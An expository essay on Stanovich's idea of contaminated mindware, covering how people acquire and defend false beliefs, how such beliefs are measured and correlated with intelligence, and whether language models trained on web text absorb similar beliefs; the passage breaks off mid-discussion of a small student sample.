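# Contaminated mindware in people and in language models trained on web text

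## What contaminated mindware means and how language models are trained

Contaminated mindware is a term from cognitive psychology for things people have learned that make them think or act less rationally. Belief in astrology is the standard example, and others include belief in lucky numbers, groundless conspiracy theories and quack medicine. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, of the University of Toronto, described the idea in his 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss* to help explain why intelligent people do foolish things. The same beliefs circulate on the web, and developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly on web text. This raises the question of whether the models acquire contaminated mindware too.

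### Mindware, missing and harmful

The word "mindware" comes from David Perkins, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, who organised his 1995 book *Outsmarting IQ* around the idea. Hertz, who reviewed the book, described mindware as software for the mind that lets a person do useful things with the data in memory. Stanovich's definition, which Eigenauer (2024) quotes in *Mindware*, covers the rules, knowledge, procedures and strategies that a person can retrieve from memory to make a decision or solve a problem. Rizeq (2019), in *An Examination of the Structure and Common Correlates of Three Domains*, also includes beliefs. Mindware therefore includes both long division and the belief that Friday the 13th is a bad day to travel.

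Stanovich says a person has a mindware gap when they lack the mindware a problem calls for. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he illustrates this with a medical puzzle. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If someone picked at random tests positive, how likely is it that this person is ill? The most common answer is 95 percent. The correct answer is roughly 2 percent, because out of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, while about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, which makes the chance about one in 51. People who answer 95 percent lack the habit of asking how common the disease is, though they may hold no false beliefs about medicine.

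Contaminated mindware is the opposite problem, in which what a person has learned does the damage. Stanovich told Visser in *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)* that his group coined the term for bodies of knowledge that foster irrational thinking. In the article *What intelligence tests miss*, which shares the book's title, Stanovich and West (2014) likewise distinguished knowledge that helps rational thought from knowledge that impedes it, with astrology as their example of the second. In a later interview, *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich said that people who hold such beliefs have "too much mindware—not too little".

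The definition has changed slightly. In the 2009 book, as summarized in *A Taxonomy of Bias*, contaminated mindware both leads to maladaptive action and resists critical evaluation. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, require only that the knowledge be incorrect and lead to suboptimal action. A false belief that someone would drop at the first correction can meet the second definition but not the first. The looser definition is more useful for comparing people with machines. In this sense, contaminated mindware is learned mindware that itself causes false beliefs or self-defeating action, and its persistence has to be determined case by case.

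Gaps and contamination often occur together. In the 1980s some psychotherapists believed they had found a way to uncover repressed memories of childhood sexual abuse. According to *A Taxonomy of Bias*, the idea spread through professional associations without evidence that it was correct. Patients who had entered therapy with no such memories began to produce elaborate ones, some involving satanic rituals, and courts convicted several people. The therapists had a gap because they did not think to look for independent evidence. The contamination was their working rule, roughly that if the patient thinks it happened then it happened, which made such evidence seem unnecessary.

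The term can be stretched too far. Eigenauer would let it cover any faulty thought process, including xenophobia and public policy that ignores data, and used that broadly it comes close to meaning "whatever the writer thinks is wrong". Stanovich ties it to two standards of rationality that cognitive scientists already use, which gives it a firmer basis.

### Two kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality is the degree to which a person's beliefs are in proportion to the evidence. Instrumental rationality means acting to get what one most wants with the resources one has. Stanovich explained in Visser's first *Interview with Keith Stanovich* that the two are connected, because actions that serve a goal have to rest on beliefs that fit the world.

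A hypothetical woman with chronic back pain buys a herbal tonic after the seller tells her that 200 of the 275 people who took it got better (73 percent). The seller leaves out that 50 of 65 similar people who took nothing also got better (77 percent). Stanovich uses these figures for an imaginary treatment in the Scientific American article, and writes that most people judge it effective even when they see all four numbers. The woman now holds a belief that the full evidence does not support, so her epistemic rationality has suffered. She also wants to get rid of the pain and keep her savings, but she spends the savings on the tonic and puts off seeing a doctor. We can say she has failed to serve her own goals without criticising them, because instrumental rationality in this narrow sense takes a person's desires as given, as Stanovich notes in Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help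 Us Make Better Choices?*

So far, the buyer's mistake could be just a gap in her knowledge, which someone could fix by teaching her to ask what happened to the people who took nothing. But suppose she has also learned that natural remedies work and that doctors suppress the proof. When a friend shows her the missing figures, she takes them as part of the suppression and orders another bottle. That belief is contaminated mindware, because it leads her to draw a false conclusion from good data and waste money each time.

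Someone can suffer one kind of damage with little of the other. A man who believes his horoscope but never acts on it has an epistemic problem and hardly any instrumental one. Someone who smokes while fully accepting the medical evidence may have mainly an instrumental problem. False beliefs can also harm people other than the believer. In Visser's first interview, Stanovich mentions police departments that hire psychics and banks that use handwriting analysis to choose staff, and cites a United States congressional committee's estimate that medical quackery wastes billions of dollars.

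### Why intelligent people act foolishly

Stanovich's idea of contaminated mindware grew out of his work on "dysrationalia", a word he coined in 1993 for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. To explain how this is possible, he divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind produces fast, automatic responses. The algorithmic mind supplies the computing power for slow, deliberate reasoning, which is what intelligence tests measure. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking habits, and it determines whether the slow reasoning starts.

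A short problem from the Scientific American article shows how the parts work. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 percent of people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is the married person looking at George; if she is not, Jack is the married person looking at her. Most people can work through both cases when told to, so they have the computing power but don't engage it on their own.

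Visser's first interview lists three sources of irrationality from the 2009 book: this over-reliance on the autonomous mind (which Stanovich elsewhere calls being a "cognitive miser"), mindware gaps, and contaminated mindware. Unlike in the Jack and Anne problem, stopping to think may not help a person with contaminated mindware. They can override their first impulse and reason at length and with great ability, but still go wrong because they retrieve astrology from memory and reason with it.

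In 2016 Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published a prototype test of rational thinking, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART. Of its twenty subtests, four deal with contaminated mindware, and *Contaminated Mindware* (2016), a chapter of the book that presents the CART, names them:

- superstitious thinking, such as belief in luck;
- antiscience attitudes, meaning distrust of science as a way of finding things out;
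- conspiracy beliefs;
- dysfunctional personal beliefs, which are convictions about oneself and one's life that get in the way of one's own ends.

All four are questionnaires in which people report their own views, while the other sixteen subtests measure performance. Stanovich has since come to doubt that conspiracy belief belongs in this group in the way the CART assumed, because real conspiracies happen.

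### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The text developers train it on is called the corpus.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, and at each point the model computes its probabilities for the next token. The program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token the author wrote. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens.

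That formula has no term for whether a sentence is true. "Handwriting reveals our personality traits" is one of the popular myths that *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) takes from a well-known debunking book. When that sentence appears in the corpus, the adjustment makes "personality" more probable after "Handwriting reveals our", just as it would if the sentence were true.

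A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model. It continues text, so when given a question it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper. Post-training teaches it to answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes a typical order of training. After pretraining come two smaller stages on further text, which the report still counts as part of building the base model. The model is then fine-tuned on worked examples of good answers. Next comes preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some standard.

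Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in the intermediate stages and 45 billion in post-training, so pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as post-training. For the later stages, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the Olmo recipe without the reinforcement learning, training on 2.1 million worked examples and then 150,000 pairs. About 300,000 of the examples came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and others included large sets of mathematics problems and exercises in following instructions precisely. Whatever a model has learned about star signs or secret plots will mostly have come from pretraining, but a comparatively small amount of post-training is enough to change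 how it responds to almost everything.

### What it means to say that a model believes something

Philosophers dispute whether a language model can literally believe anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives this as the easiest argument that one can: a model that correctly names the capital of France seems to know that it is Paris, and knowledge is true, well-supported belief, so the model has beliefs. The paper then raises three difficulties. People can learn about the world from a model without the model knowing anything, as they can from a printed atlas. The model's internal states might track only which words tend to follow which, without representing anything beyond the text. And even a state that represents the world need not be a belief, because a belief is correct only if it is true, while imagining something has no such standard. This last point has some force against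 a base model, because training scores its predictions against what an author wrote next, whether or not that was true.

Researchers who run experiments usually avoid the dispute. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently affirms the claim or produces text that agrees with it. The paper used this test to measure whether models' answers were accurate and logically coherent. Mistral models with extra training in following instructions did about as well as those that were only pretrained. This is weak evidence that post-training can leave a model's beliefs largely unchanged, since the models are now old and the multiple-choice format left little room for differences to appear.

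However, answers to direct questions are weak evidence of contaminated mindware. Many people can recite what astrologers say about Scorpios, but a believer also draws conclusions from it and plans the week around it. Here, "a model's belief" is therefore shorthand for a stable pattern in what the model says, infers and does, whether or not the model has experiences. A model that affirmed a myth in a quiz but ignored it when giving advice would only partly have the belief.

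### From a culture to a corpus

A language model picks up patterns from its training text much as a person picks up beliefs from a culture, and it may acquire harmful ones along with the rest. These could be isolated statements or ways of reasoning. Mindware covers both, since it includes rules and strategies as well as single beliefs. A model might repeat that the moon landings were staged but otherwise handle evidence well. Or it might have acquired a readiness to explain events by secret plots, and apply it to events that no text in the corpus mentions. The second possibility is more serious, because a developer can correct false statements one by one but can't correct a habit that way. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) describes it as unclear whether models reproduce this kind of general conspiratorial belief. Bad mindware can harm a person's own health or savings, but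 a model has neither, so the harm would fall on the user who follows its advice or on the task it is carrying out.

The comparison between people and language models is imperfect because they encounter beliefs in different ways. People take many of their beliefs from parents, relatives and friends at an age when, as Stanovich points out in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, they cannot yet examine them, and some never come across the rebuttal. A web corpus contains text by both believers and debunkers. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* expects models to have encountered both, and asks whether they would copy the human pattern of belief or tell fact from fiction. Exposure to both sides should help a model, but pretraining penalises it for poor predictions whether the text comes from an astrologer or an astronomer. The model therefore has to become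 good at predicting both, and the penalty alone does not determine which of them its answer will resemble when someone asks a plain question.

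## How people acquire such beliefs and why they keep them

People learn most of what they know from others and check very little of it. This usually works well. For example, people can know that the Earth goes round the Sun without making the observations themselves. But they also pick up false and harmful beliefs this way. To explain why some of these become so common, Stanovich considers not only the people who hold them but also what makes some beliefs more likely than others to spread.

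### Beliefs that people copy from one another

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that ideas and habits spread by copying, somewhat as genes do, and he called each such unit a "meme". The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea, and Stanovich, in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), treats people as hosts for both genes and memes. A gene can become common without benefiting its carriers, as long as it gets copied. In *Rationality, Evolution, and the Meme Concept*, Stanovich says the theory's fundamental insight is that a belief, likewise, may spread without being true or helping the person who holds it.

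The simplest example is a chain letter that threatens misfortune to anyone who does not send it on to five people. If one recipient in four obeys, each letter leads to 1.25 new ones on average, so the number in circulation grows even though the letter is false and useless. The instruction to copy the letter and the fear of not doing so are enough to explain why it spreads, and letters without these two features die out.

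*A Taxonomy of Bias* lists four reasons Stanovich gives for the spread of mindware:

- It helps the people who hold it, as knowing which mushrooms are poisonous does.
- It suits dispositions that people already have from evolution.
- It leads people to have more children, who are likely to take to it in their turn. Some religious beliefs do this.
- It has features of its own that keep it going, as the chain letter does.

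Stanovich regards the first three as fairly uncontroversial. The fourth is the main explanation for contaminated mindware, though a harmful belief can also spread by looking like a helpful one. About half of Albania's adults fell victim to Ponzi schemes, which pay early investors with the money of later ones. Because the early investors do get paid, the belief that the scheme works looks like useful knowledge to their neighbours.

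The analogy between memes and genes is loose. Philosophy Now's *A Memetic Analysis of Narratives and Conspiracies* concedes that memes do not change at random and that people can deliberately interfere with their selection. The anthropologists Dan Sperber, Pascal Boyer and Scott Atran raise a deeper objection. They argue that people rebuild an idea from what they hear, rather than copying it as a cell copies DNA, and that the make-up of the human mind pushes the result in certain directions. Conspiracy theories, for instance, appeal to a general readiness to see someone's intention behind events and to watch for danger. This objection counts against treating the study of memes as a science like genetics, but not against the claim that beliefs can succeed for reasons other than truth or usefulness. *Whence pseudoscience?* (Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman, 2018) keeps that claim, drops most of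 the comparison with genetics, and looks for what causes some beliefs and not others to become widespread.

If the features of a belief explain why people cling to it, as Stanovich proposes, then the same person should be stubborn about one belief and reasonable about another. He reports this pattern in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI* for myside bias, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of what one already thinks. People who show strong myside bias on one topic do not necessarily show it on another, and some beliefs provoke much more of it than others.

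On this basis, he advises people to ask whether the beliefs they already hold have ever passed a test: whether any observation could count against them, and whether they are consistent with the person's other beliefs. He says people should treat their beliefs as hypotheses rather than possessions, and be most suspicious of what they learned as children. In Visser's first interview he adds the question of whether a belief serves our interests as human beings, and calls the demand for falsifiability "a wonderful inoculation" against many bad beliefs. These are reasons to check a belief rather than drop it, since children learn true things, such as multiplication tables, from the same adults who teach them superstitions.

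### How a belief system resists refutation

Many contaminated beliefs survive even though the evidence against them is strong and easy to find, and sceptics have published it for decades. Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman, philosophers at Ghent University, explained this survival by the way the belief systems are built. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) collects this work. An immunizing strategy, in their terms, is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to protect a belief system from evidence or criticism, as when a psychic blames a failed test on tiredness. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the belief system, such as the claim that psychic powers are elusive by nature. Boudry admits that the line between the two is often hard to draw, because an excuse that people repeat for long enough tends to become doctrine.

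A belief system can avoid refutation by claiming nothing that an observation could contradict. It can be vague from the start, or it can make a bold claim and retreat from it later. When the Second Coming did not take place in 1873–74, the Jehovah's Witnesses argued that Christ had returned on time, but as an invisible spirit. No one could check the new claim, and the group did not have to admit that the old one had failed.

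Conspiracy theories have a defence of another kind, in which missing evidence counts as evidence. David Jacobs, a history professor who believes that aliens abduct people, explains the weakness of his case by saying that the aliens cloud the memories of their victims. There is some sense in this, since competent plotters would hide their tracks. The mistake lies in treating an empty file as support. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government is hiding a crashed alien craft. They also think there is a 20 percent chance that a search of the archives will turn up a suspicious memo, which would raise their belief to 60 percent. By the rules of probability, their present belief has to equal the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is:

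0.30 = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × *x*

This gives *x* = 0.225, so their belief should fall to 22.5 percent if the search finds nothing. The fall is small because a good cover-up would also leave nothing to find, but the belief still has to fall. Someone whose belief rises whether or not the memo appears is no longer proportioning it to the evidence.

Believers can use the same reasoning to dismiss critics. Sigmund Freud wrote that people who reject psychoanalysis are resisting it because of their own repressed wishes, and that their intellectual objections are this resistance in disguise. Conspiracy theorists similarly suspect that people who disagree with them have taken bribes or fallen for the official story. In both cases the believer can explain why the critic objects, and so feels no need to answer the objection and sees each new critic as further confirmation.

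Finally, a belief can deter people from questioning or testing it. Some belief systems teach that faith without evidence is a virtue, and some lead their followers to attack anyone who speaks against them. Others make people afraid to test them. *A Taxonomy of Bias* gives the example of groups practising female genital mutilation who believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. A single safe delivery would refute this, but a parent who believes it would have to risk a child's life to find out.

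Good scientists also resist evidence, so resistance alone is not a sign of contamination. Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, recounts that the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated ages for the Earth and the Sun that were far too short for evolution. Darwin and his supporters could not refute him, but they set the problem aside and carried on, and later work proved them right. Boudry, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, distinguishes such cases by whether a theory does more than explain away objections. Darwin's theory went on to explain new facts, while the claim that Christ had returned invisibly explained only why nobody had seen him return.

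### Astrology worked through

Suppose an astrologer tells a man that "a father figure stands behind you", a statement Boudry uses as typical. Over the next month his boss may back him in a meeting, his father may telephone, an old teacher may write, or he may dream of his grandfather. If ten such events would seem to fit, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of happening that month, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. That chance is the same whatever his star sign, so a match is no evidence for astrology. But when his boss stands up for him, the man doesn't consider the nine other events that would also have fit, and he concludes that this is what the astrologer meant. A related mistake is the Barnum effect, in which people rate a vague personality description as an accurate portrait of themselves even when it would fit almost anyone.

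Encouraged, he asks a more specific question, and the astrologer tells him he will get a promotion by June. June passes without one. She can now say that the stars meant a more personal kind of growth, or that their position at his conception interfered with the forecast from his birth date. He cannot check the second explanation, because hardly anyone knows the moment of their conception. He counted the earlier hit as evidence for astrology, but either explanation lets him avoid counting the miss against it.

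A sceptical friend suggests testing whether the astrologer can match birth charts to strangers. She may decline. Boudry notes that successful astrologers are especially careful not to make risky claims when sceptics question them. She could also use an argument common in alternative medicine, that every person is unique and statistics are therefore irrelevant. By now the man has paid for a dozen consultations, and giving up astrology would mean admitting that he has wasted the money. No one has needed to threaten him or tell him about a plot, because vague predictions and a supply of excuses are enough to sustain belief in astrology.

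### Why believers use these defences

Wishful thinking cannot fully explain why people hold false beliefs, since many widespread ones, such as those about witchcraft and eternal damnation, are terrifying. People also seem unable to believe whatever they please. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that they reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification for it, because they like to think of themselves as objective. In research Boudry cites, for example, sports gamblers remembered their losses better than their wins because they had gone over the losses looking for the piece of bad luck that made each one a near win.

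The more a person has at stake in a belief, the more pressure they feel to justify it. Boudry imagines two people, Anna and Paul, who begin to suspect that they are psychic. Anna tests herself in private and drops the idea when she fails. Paul has already told his friends and given readings, so he explains his failures away. Leon Festinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of a doomsday cult. After the world did not end, the followers who had resigned from their jobs and given away their belongings became more fervent, while those who had stayed at home and kept their possessions were more likely to give up the belief. However, the people who gave everything away were probably the firmest believers to begin with, so the difference may not be due entirely to what they had at stake.

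Boudry thinks these protections usually arise because beliefs undergo selection, not through deliberate dishonesty, though they can look dishonest from outside. An astrologer who makes bold, checkable predictions will embarrass herself and lose clients, while one who happens to speak vaguely, or has picked up a good excuse from a colleague, stays in business and teaches others. Over time, the surviving practices are well protected even if no one set out to protect them. This explanation is plausible and would account for the same few devices turning up in such different places, but it rests on examples that Boudry chose because they survived. A stronger test would take a large set of new belief systems, record how well protected each one was, and count which of them lasted.

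### Reasonable trust in unreliable sources

Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, once held a similar view, but in *Bad Beliefs* he argues that people usually arrive at bad beliefs by reasoning well from misleading evidence, like a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map. He defines a bad belief as one that conflicts with the publicly available view of the relevant experts.

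The evidence Levy has in mind is mostly about whom to trust. Few people can assess climate data themselves, so they rely on credentials, track records, skill in argument and agreement among experts, all of which others can fake. Opponents of climate science set up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose reports copied the format of those of the United Nations panel. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like scientific journals. Honest research can also mislead, as in a mathematical model by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall that Levy cites. Propagandists in the model publicise only sound studies that by chance reached the wrong result, and policymakers grow more confident of the false view while scientists converge on the true one. Levy calls all this epistemic pollution. He admits that when he reads a sophisticated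 climate sceptic he cannot tell from the arguments alone who is right, and that he sides with the mainstream partly because he is disposed to defer to it.

Levy's account predicts that believers and non-believers reason in much the same way, and that moving a person to an environment with honest signs of expertise would change their beliefs without changing how they think. It also leads him to disagree with Stanovich's advice that people examine their beliefs. Levy thinks a layperson who does this on a technical question risks losing knowledge they already have, and is better off deferring to the experts. For a similar reason, he doubts in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* that lessons in critical thinking achieve much.

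One reply to Levy is that people treat the same information differently. In 1979 Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side found more faults in the study it disagreed with. Levy could answer that someone with good grounds for a view is right to distrust a study that contradicts it, so the experiment does not refute him. But it does suggest that cleaning up the information would not be enough once people have taken sides. The two accounts are also closer than they appear. Stanovich now says that the public is "quite rational" in trusting universities less on politically charged subjects, where he thinks nearly all researchers share the same bias.

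### Beliefs that people hold idly or for company

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disputes the view, shared by Stanovich and Levy, that large numbers of people are seriously mistaken. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people are hard to fool about things that affect them, and that they affirm many of their strange beliefs but do little about them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding abused children. One believer went there with a rifle to free them. Almost all the others did nothing of the kind, and it is hard to see how they could have stayed at home if they had believed the story in the way people believe that their own street is on fire.

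Mercier's account therefore predicts a gap between what people say and what they do, which widens when acting on the belief would require a greater sacrifice. There is plenty of evidence of this gap. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey observed that people who believe in telepathy still telephone their friends. The anthropologist Eli Sagan wrote that he had never heard of a people who sang over their spears before a war and then left them behind.

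Boudry gives two answers. First, some people do act on such beliefs, with terrible consequences. Documented cases include fighters who went into battle practically unarmed because they trusted in magical protection, and patients who died after refusing treatment in favor of prayer or alternative therapy. Second, a people who relied on singing alone, without spears, would not have lived to pass on the custom, so the beliefs that remain are those that leave room for ordinary precautions. People may hold these beliefs quite sincerely. The therapists who accepted recovered memories of ritual abuse also acted on their belief. Mercier is probably right about many casual believers, but a survey answer alone does not show which kind of believer gave it.

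Daniel Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues in *Socially Adaptive Belief* (2021) that people may keep beliefs of no practical use because those beliefs can bring social rewards, such as approval, status and a reputation for loyalty. If a single voter is wrong about climate policy, the climate hardly changes, but a voter who disagrees with all their friends suffers for it every day. A false belief can therefore benefit the person who holds it, and people's reasoning shifts toward such beliefs without their noticing.

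Unlike the others, this account predicts that a belief will weaken when the social reward for it goes away, even if the evidence stays the same. If Paul, the would-be psychic, holds his belief for his friends' approval, their mockery should help him lose it, whereas it might make him defend the belief harder if he holds it to avoid feeling foolish. The main difficulty is testing this prediction, because the reward seldom changes by itself in real life. Friends also provide information, and someone who leaves a religious group stops hearing its arguments as well as its praise. Social reward also does little to explain why someone reads a horoscope alone.

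### Group loyalty and the limits of intelligence

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, concentrates on beliefs that have come to signal membership in a group, such as American views on guns and climate change. He argues that people use their reasoning to protect their standing in that group. His account is distinctive in predicting that better reasoners will disagree more on these topics, because they are better at finding the answer their group approves of. On topics that don't signal membership, greater skill should just make people more accurate.

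A 2013 study by Kahan and colleagues tested this. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants who were better with numbers were especially biased when they evaluated a piece of research on gun control. They were generous to the findings if they agreed with them, and used their skills to attack them if they didn't. One would not expect this from Levy's account, since skill with numbers should help a person who is simply following the evidence.

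Kahan's result is hard to reconcile with Stanovich's conclusion that myside bias has no correlation with intelligence, which would mean that able people are no more biased than others. On either finding, intelligence doesn't protect people from myside bias. Kahan's account also covers fewer beliefs than the others do. It fits those that divide political camps, but not those unrelated to politics, such as a belief in lucky numbers.

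Boudry gives a more general reason why intelligence may not protect people from bad beliefs. Anyone can acquire a bad belief from a trusted friend or a persuasive book. Once committed to it, people can use their ability to spot flaws in arguments and think of alternative explanations just as well to defend it. The Harvard psychiatrist John Mack, for example, became a firm believer in alien abductions, and the cosmologist Frank Tipler tried to derive Christian dogma from the equations of physics. Boudry also cites Mercier's suggestion that intelligent people may encounter more bad ideas because they learn more through discussion and argument, and so pick up some false beliefs along with many true ones.

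In a thought experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, everyone in North America takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes up with a larger working memory. *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (Stanovich, 2018) predicts that very little would improve. People would go on using the same ineffective medical treatments and making the same poor financial decisions, only faster, because the pill adds computing power but doesn't change their beliefs or give them a new reason to question them.

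None of this implies that intelligent people hold more such beliefs on average. *A Taxonomy of Bias* cites a survey of a Canadian branch of Mensa, a club for people with very high IQs, in which 44 percent believed in astrology and 56 percent in visitors from outer space. Steven Pinker's *Rationality* gives a much lower figure for belief in astrology among the general population, 25 percent. But Mensa members are not a representative sample of intelligent people, and comparable groups did not answer the same questions in the two surveys. The Mensa figures show little more than that people with very high IQs can believe in astrology.

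## Measuring these beliefs and their link to intelligence

Psychologists test whether intelligent people hold fewer contaminated beliefs by giving the same people a belief questionnaire and a cognitive ability test, then checking whether the scores correlate. They mostly find that people who score higher on the ability test endorse these beliefs somewhat less, but the size of the difference depends on who takes part and on what the questionnaire counts as a contaminated belief.

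### The questionnaires

In nearly all the questionnaires, people use a numbered scale to rate how much they agree with each statement. Their score is the total or average of these ratings.

The CART uses this format for all four of its contaminated-mindware subtests. Rizeq adapted ten statements from the antiscience attitudes subtest, including "Evidence from science is usually biased or wrong" and one about trusting gut feeling over a scientific finding. Participants answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). To measure superstition, Stanovich's group had earlier used statements such as "I have personal possessions that bring me luck at times". Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2019) gave these statements to students in Croatia, with a five-point scale, in *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students*. The CART's conspiracy subtest has 24 items about particular alleged plots. The fourth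 subtest, on dysfunctional personal beliefs, has played little part in the debate about intelligence.

Questionnaires about particular conspiracy theories go out of date and don't work well across countries. For example, theories about the London bombings of July 2005 are much better known in Britain than elsewhere. Brotherton, French and Pickering (2013), in *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, therefore wrote 75 statements that don't mention specific events, gave them to 489 volunteers, and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. They found five themes: crimes by governments, secret control of the world, cover-ups of alien contact, hidden threats to people's health and freedom, and the control of information. Their Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale covers all five with 15 statements, such as "Secret organizations communicate with extraterrestrials, but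 keep this fact from the public". People answer each on a scale from 1 (definitely not true) to 5 (definitely true), with 3 for unsure.

The Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, which Martin Bruder and colleagues published in the same year, is meant to measure conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. It has only five statements, which are vaguer and don't mention any particular plot. One is "There are secret organizations that greatly influence political decisions", and another is that events with no obvious connection often result from secret activities. The original has 11 answer points, though Ståhl and van Prooijen used seven in *Epistemic Rationality*, from "certainly not" to "certainly". Psychologists use these two scales more than any others. The systematic review *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs* counted 62 studies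 that used the first and 57 that used the second.

The Pseudoscience Endorsement Scale measures belief in false claims that pass for science. People rate 20 statements, such as that radiation from mobile phones increases the risk of a brain tumour, from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). In *A validation of the Pseudoscience Endorsement Scale*, Torres, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2023) gave an English version to 510 adults representative of the United States population. The average score was 3.74, a little below the midpoint of 4. The same people averaged only 2.80 on a seven-point scale of paranormal beliefs, so pseudoscience seems to be more respectable. However, one of the 20 statements, that vitamin or mineral supplements can improve health and prevent diseases, is true for people who have a deficiency. Answers to it did not fit well with the rest, and it was one of eight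 statements that Torres and colleagues removed to make a shorter scale.

Someone who answers "not sure" to every statement on the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale scores 3, which is higher than the 2.32 average among American adults in the study by Torres and colleagues. An above-average score can therefore reflect uncertainty rather than belief in conspiracies. This also applies when researchers give such questionnaires to language models.

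### One kind of belief or several

If all these beliefs came from a single general gullibility, one score would be enough to measure contaminated mindware. Rizeq tested this by asking 321 undergraduates aged 18 to 30 to rate statements about the paranormal, conspiracies and science. If the gullibility account is right, a student's opinion of horoscopes should predict their opinion of secret world government about as well as it predicts their opinion of psychics.

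The answers did not follow that pattern. Rizeq compared statistical models using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least .90. A model with one underlying factor scored .60. A model with three related factors, for paranormal, conspiracy and antiscience beliefs, scored .80. Adding smaller groupings within the paranormal factor, such as superstition and seeing the future, raised the score to .85, and dropping statements that were weakly tied to their own factor raised it to .91. The same structure appeared in a second study with adolescents.

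The three factors correlated at between .34 and .43, so students who held one kind of belief were more likely to hold the others. Rizeq also tried adding a general factor above the three. It reflected the paranormal statements much more than the other two sets, which suggests that it measured belief in the paranormal rather than something common to all three.

The CART's developers, by contrast, found that one factor could account for scores on their superstition, antiscience and conspiracy subtests. The two results are compatible. A single factor will usually describe three total scores well if they all correlate with one another, and finding finer divisions requires the separate answers to dozens of statements. However, the order of Rizeq's questionnaire may have exaggerated the divisions, because the conspiracy statements came in one block and the antiscience statements in another, and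 people tend to answer neighbouring questions alike. It seems safest to say that these beliefs share some causes, but that nobody can infer a person's view of vaccines from their view of lucky numbers.

### How closely belief follows intelligence

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 0, intelligence scores don't help predict how much people believe, while at −1 they predict it exactly, and the most intelligent people believe least. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in belief that is associated with variation in intelligence. For *r* = −.20, this is .20 × .20 = .04, or 4 percent. If both scores follow a bell curve, 44 percent of the more intelligent half of the population would fall in the more believing half, compared with 56 percent of the less intelligent half.

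Three studies that used tests of cognitive ability found the following.

| Study | Participants | Test of ability | Belief | *r* | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erceg and colleagues | 159 students | Visual patterns | Superstition and paranormal | −.04 | 0.2% |
| Rizeq | 321 students | Visual patterns and vocabulary | Paranormal | −.14 | 2% |
| | | | Conspiracy | −.15 | 2% |
| | | | Antiscience | −.23 | 5% |
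| Ståhl and van Prooijen | 322 adults online | Numeracy and vocabulary | Paranormal | −.23 | 5% |
| | | | Conspiracy | −.33 | 11% |

Erceg and colleagues took their result as support for Stanovich's idea of dysrationalia, since intelligence was the only thing they measured that had no link with belief. A tendency to trust one's intuition, for example, correlated with belief at .35. But they warned that their sample could have hidden a link. All the participants were students of the humanities and social sciences in Zagreb and Split, most did well on the intelligence test, and few were superstitious, so there was little variation in either. University admission could also conceal a link that exists among people in general, because students of lower ability may have got in thanks to habits of mind that also discourage superstition. Finally, with only 159 people, the usual calculation shows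 that the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.20 to .12, a range that includes Rizeq's figure for paranormal beliefs.

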